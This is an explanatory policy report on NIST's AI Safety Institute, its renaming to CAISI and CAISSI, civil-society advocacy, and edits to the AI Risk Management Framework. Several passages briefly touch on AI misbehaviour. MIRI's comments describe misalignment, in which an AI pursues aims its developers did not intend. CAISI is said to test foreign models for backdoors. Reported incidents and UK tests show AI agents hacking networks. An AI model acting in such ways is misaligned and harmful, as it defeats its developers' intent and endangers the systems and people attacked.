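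Kelly, AISI's director, pointed out that other regulators already had authority over loans and jobs. The signatories of the March 2024 letter had anticipated this point, arguing that NIST's work complements enforcement. An investigator who suspects that a tool discriminates needs an accepted way to measure it, and NIST is better placed than most civil-rights offices to develop one. This is a strong reason for NIST to do the work, but not necessarily through AISI. NIST was testing face recognition long before the institute existed, and Givens herself had wanted sector agencies to write much of the detailed guidance.

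Some researchers wanted NIST to pay more attention to the most extreme risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction from advanced AI. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) acknowledged AISI's focus on misuse but said later guidance was needed on accidents and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. MIRI also warned that tests could create a false sense of security. It asked for concrete "red lines", outside review of risk thresholds, and procedures for quickly withdrawing a model that proved unacceptably dangerous.

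Like CDT, MIRI thought that AI 800-1 left out something important, which complicates the idea that AISI had simply sided with people worried about catastrophe. If AISI had added everything the two groups wanted, its guide to misuse would have become a guide to nearly all AI risks. MIRI asked for separate guidance in future, and CDT ended up with a similar view of discrimination. CDT also noticed the same gap as MIRI, pointing out in 2025 that the draft did not cover accidental harms.

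NIST has since done some work in that area. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, who discussed harms from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse. The report collects participants' views on how to prepare for and respond to incidents, so it is a small step towards the guidance MIRI wanted.

In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), written before AISI existed, five researchers asked NIST to keep a passage stating that development should stop where "catastrophic risks are present" or severe harms are already occurring. They also objected to NIST narrowing parts of the framework to the "most significant risks", because an organisation might cheaply fix several smaller ones. Their comments support work on catastrophe within a broad framework but give little support to an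 institute that works only on catastrophe.

CDT did not directly disagree with either group. Its claim that testing, monitoring and planning help against many risks would also apply to misalignment. That risk is harder to measure, though, because auditors can count the applicants rejected in hiring but have no comparable record for a disaster that has not happened.

### What the evidence looks like in 2026

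The letter's description of serious AI risks as speculative no longer fits cyberattacks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two incidents from that year. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack that compromised a number of devices. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory in which AI agents looked for new techniques, tested malicious code against security products and reported the results.

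In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that, in controlled tests, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Nobody was defending the network and the models' safeguards were off, so the result shows what the models can do, not how often real attacks would succeed. GAO relied on industry reports. Despite these limits, the real incidents and controlled tests together show that AI-enabled hacking is no longer a theoretical risk.

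Neither source contains much about human extinction, which is the risk the signatories had called speculative. Success against a computer network is also poor evidence about biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory skill. The February attack supports the signatories' argument, elsewhere in the letter, that people's behaviour and institutional habits can matter to cybersecurity at least as much as technical flaws do. The attacker got in with stolen credentials, through devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

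In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the applicants' apparent race and gender so that differences in the scores would not reflect differences in qualifications. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that this could change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

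An effect of that size is small for any one applicant, who would not be able to see it. Across 100,000 applicants from a disadvantaged group, it would mean 1,000 to 3,000 fewer hires. The direction of the bias also matters, because Amazon's abandoned tool had penalised women. An employer cannot assume that this year's model has the same biases as last decade's, and can find out only by testing it. The experiment did not measure how employers use such scores, so it shows that the models are biased but not how many people have lost jobs as a result.

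The institute, now in its third form, still concentrates on security. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) gives its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The signatories of 2024 also wanted NIST to follow the evidence, which they expected to favour work on discrimination. Researchers can demonstrate bias in résumé scores about as readily as they can demonstrate hacking, so the evidence alone does not explain why the institute's list includes hacking and omits bias. The choice depends on whether officials think the institute exists to protect national security or to measure the harms of AI more generally.

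## What changed under the Trump administration, and how did Givens and CDT respond?

The second Trump administration continued NIST's AI work but shifted its focus towards national security and commercial competition. In 2025 it renamed AISI and told NIST to cut certain subjects from the AI RMF. The cuts mattered more to CDT than the new name because CDT relied on the AI RMF to cover discrimination, which AISI had never addressed.

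CDT responded through its filings and through Samir Jain, its vice president of policy. No statement by Givens on the renaming or the cuts has been found, though she may have made one.

### An appeal to Trump's first term

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had given NIST many of its AI tasks. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which required a new AI Action Plan. The AI RMF survived because NIST had written it under the 2020 act of Congress. AISI had no statute of its own, so the Secretary of Commerce could reshape it with an announcement.

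When the White House asked for comments on the plan, CDT (2025) replied on 14 March and based its argument on three documents from Trump's first term. In Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, Trump called for technical standards and for the protection of civil liberties and privacy. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, required federal agencies to respect civil rights, manage risk and monitor performance when they bought or used AI. In a November 2020 memorandum, M-21-06, the White House budget office advised agencies considering rules for private companies to take account of fairness and non-discrimination in AI systems' decisions.

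CDT argued that NIST had then worked with companies, other agencies and civil society to produce an AI RMF that "closely mirrors" the principles of Executive Order 13960. Bipartisan groups in the House and Senate had endorsed similar principles, as had many companies. By this account, the framework was part of a consensus that Trump had started.

CDT asked the White House to have NIST keep building on the framework. It wrote that standards should address weapons and dual-use models, but also the current problems of privacy loss, discrimination, and systems that do not work or do not suit their purpose. It wanted guidance on measuring qualities such as fairness, partly because small businesses need outside help to judge AI tools. It also asked that civil society groups have a real part in writing the standards.

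Most of this repeated what CDT had told NIST a year earlier, but the filing said more about adoption, trust and American leadership. It even presented bias partly as a source of waste. CDT wrote that a biased police tool could waste investigators' time by sending them after the wrong suspect, and at worst could deprive someone of their liberty. But the filing also criticized the administration, complaining that its cost-cutting unit, the Department of Government Efficiency, seemed to be using AI without transparency.

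This was sensible advocacy, because the first-term documents do mention civil rights and a government is more likely to keep its own policy than to adopt an opponent's. But Executive Order 13960 covers the federal government's own AI, and the memorandum advises agencies on regulation. Neither commits a later administration to a NIST framework for private companies. Officials have reason to edit the text carefully because NIST reached it by consensus, but they are not obliged to leave it unchanged.

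The two sides could also both use the word "discrimination" while disagreeing about how to detect it. In April 2025, a month after CDT filed, Trump told agencies to give low priority to adverse-impact cases. An official could therefore oppose discrimination, in line with the first-term documents, and still reject comparing selection rates, which would reveal it in the retail chain's software.

Many civil society groups shared CDT's concerns. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed 10,068 comments on the plan. It found that close to 94 per cent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest and responsible AI, while 41 per cent of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer restraints.

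### From AISI to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

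Lutnick did not name an act of censorship or a company that AISI's standards had held back. AISI had no power to regulate anyone. He also did not argue that voluntary guidance becomes a burden once regulators and customers adopt it, though that is a reasonable worry.

| | AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
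| Risks it named | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not among the tasks its director described | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | A network of national safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology |
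| Discrimination | Left to the AI RMF and other documents | Not mentioned |

For CDT, the main loss was in the list of risks. Lutnick's list omits abusive sexual images, which AISI had covered, although he offered it only as examples.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the centre's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

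Carvão and colleagues saw a deeper change, arguing that security is measurable but potentially narrow, whereas a commitment to safety implies an effort to reduce harm more broadly and over the long term. They also noted that OpenAI had suggested in March that the government make AISI a "front door" for companies. Lutnick did make CAISI the industry's main point of contact, though FedScoop's reporter thought AISI had already played that role.

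CAISI's later work supports the view that the testing survived. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre worked with the UK AI Security Institute to help OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, and that both companies described the resulting improvements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

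The evaluations NIST lists are also evidence of new priorities. They cover several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. But Carvão and colleagues probably made the old institute sound broader than it was. Raimondo had already put national security and public safety first, and neither version of the institute would have given much help to an applicant rejected by biased software.

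The change's effect on the centre's staff is less clear. A week after the announcement, Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, told an advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST. His slides listed six other acting heads of offices and laboratories (NIST, 2025), which suggests turnover among the agency's leaders but doesn't show how many AI specialists left.

The government tightened its hold over AI developers in June 2026. In an executive order, Trump called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information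 reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. CAISI's share of the work is therefore unclear.

In 2023, Givens had asked Congress to require testing of systems that others could use in high-risk settings such as hiring. The government now focused its pressure on frontier models and applied it through executive action, which a president can reverse without Congress.

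### The order to edit the AI RMF

The White House released its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI RMF (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The White House did not define what counts as a reference to DEI, so much depends on how NIST reads the instruction. In the 2023 text, NIST warned that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and listed managing harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Neither passage uses the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion". On a narrow reading, NIST can delete a few phrases and still expect the retail chain to check its hiring software for bias. But a broad reading could remove the guidance on bias, and the chain could then follow the whole framework without comparing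 the rates for men and women. Employment law would still apply, but the chain might not learn of a problem until somebody sued.

In a statement reproduced by Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Jain called the plan "a missed opportunity". He objected to weakening the AI RMF by deleting "some of the real risks that AI poses", and to the plan's pressure on states not to regulate AI. He welcomed other parts of the plan, including its support for openly available models, AI evaluations and security.

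The instruction also undid part of a compromise CDT had made four months earlier. In its March comments on AI 800-1, CDT (2025) had accepted a guide to misuse that left out discrimination, because developers could consult the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile on that subject. If NIST now cuts back the AI RMF's treatment of bias, developers will have less guidance on discrimination, and AI 800-1 will still not cover it.

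In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, the Foundation for American Innovation called the edits an important step towards restoring public trust in AI standards and refocusing documents such as the AI RMF on actual risks. This argument has some merit, because companies use a voluntary standard only if they accept it, and some will distrust one that seems partisan. CDT had relied on much the same idea when it praised the AI RMF as a consensus document.

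But the White House chose what to remove by topic, without showing that the risks were unreal or badly measured. Misinformation, for example, can simply be a defect in a product that people use to find facts. Edits made on a president's instruction may also do little to build trust, since the next president can reverse them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supported the plan, warned in Iyer's collection that a future administration could easily undo many of Trump's AI policies.

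Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, warned in a statement that the changes "could preclude AI developers from considering discriminatory and unfair harms". "Preclude" is too strong for a voluntary document, since developers may test for any harm they like. The more likely effect is that harms NIST drops also disappear from companies' checklists and contracts, without anyone deciding to ignore them.

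Developers who sell to the government had a further reason for caution. The White House wanted agencies to buy language models only from companies whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order on the subject that both critics and supporters called the "Woke AI" order. In an August newsletter, CDT (2025) pointed to its new analysis of how hard it is to define and measure a "neutral" model. CDT had made a similar point about fairness to NIST in 2024. Developers who are unsure what an official will call ideological may decide it is safer not to adjust their models for racial bias at all.

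Other parts of the plan were compatible with some of CDT's goals. The White House told NIST to publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems for "compliance with existing law", which includes civil-rights law, so an agency could test for unlawful discrimination without mentioning DEI. The White House also told NIST to lead work on standards for particular sectors, as Givens had wanted in 2023, but the plan's examples were health care, energy and agriculture, and one aim was to measure how much AI raises productivity.

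### NIST's work in 2026

More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST still had the 2023 text on its website, under a notice that a revised version was in progress. It appears not to have published the revision by early December. Companies can still use the passages on bias, but they do not know which ones NIST will keep.

CAISI meanwhile produced a draft, AI 800-2, on how to test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score different models in the same way. CAISI wanted these tests to be valid, transparent and easy for others to reproduce. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

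Eighteen civil society groups praised NIST's effort in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Their main complaint was that the draft did not explain how to test for unequal treatment or outcomes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which joined the letter, reports that the groups wanted NIST to explicitly require civil-rights principles and to have separate benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice (EPIC, 2026).

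EPIC's announcement names only EPIC and the National Fair Housing Alliance, so it does not show whether CDT signed, and no separate CDT comment on AI 800-2 has been found. The requests resemble what CDT asked for in 2024, but that similarity does not justify attributing them to CDT or Givens.

A hiring benchmark could show whether a model scores equally qualified men and women differently, but not whether the retail chain's recruiters treat the score as a cut-off or as one piece of evidence. A record of the model alone would also leave out the recruiters. CDT raised a related problem in its comments on another NIST project, a draft standard for documenting datasets and models, and asked for clearer guidance on documenting the whole system, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

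On 29 May, NIST (2026) published a Federal Register notice changing the AI Safety Institute Consortium's name to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revising its research scope. Its more than 280 members did not have to reapply, but NIST said in its announcement that they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. CDT, an early member, would have had to agree to the new direction to stay.

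The Consortium now has six task groups. Two of them, on evaluation methods and on templates for documenting AI systems, cover work that CDT has long requested. Another is developing tools to assess the risks and effects of AI and could in principle study discrimination, but none of the six has hiring, housing or lending as its stated subject. One group will look for ways to reduce misinformation and other faults in language models so that intelligence analysts can rely on them, although NIST is under orders to remove references to misinformation from its general guidance.

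Membership is open to nonprofits, but NIST asked for "technically capable" organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. CDT has its own AI Governance Lab and could meet that test, but a local disability group that has seen a benefits system fail its members might not. Yet CDT had told the White House that such groups are needed to spot problems in their own communities.

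TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" at the end of September 2026. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA officials hurrying to change the agency's communications and digital systems to match. By November CAISI had been renamed again, to its present name, CAISSI. NIST gives the centre almost exactly the six tasks that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

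Some members of Congress want to establish the centre by law. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the centre would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put it into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A Senate bill, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would establish both a centre and a consortium by statute. This would make them harder for a later Secretary of Commerce to abolish, but most of their standards and tests would remain voluntary.
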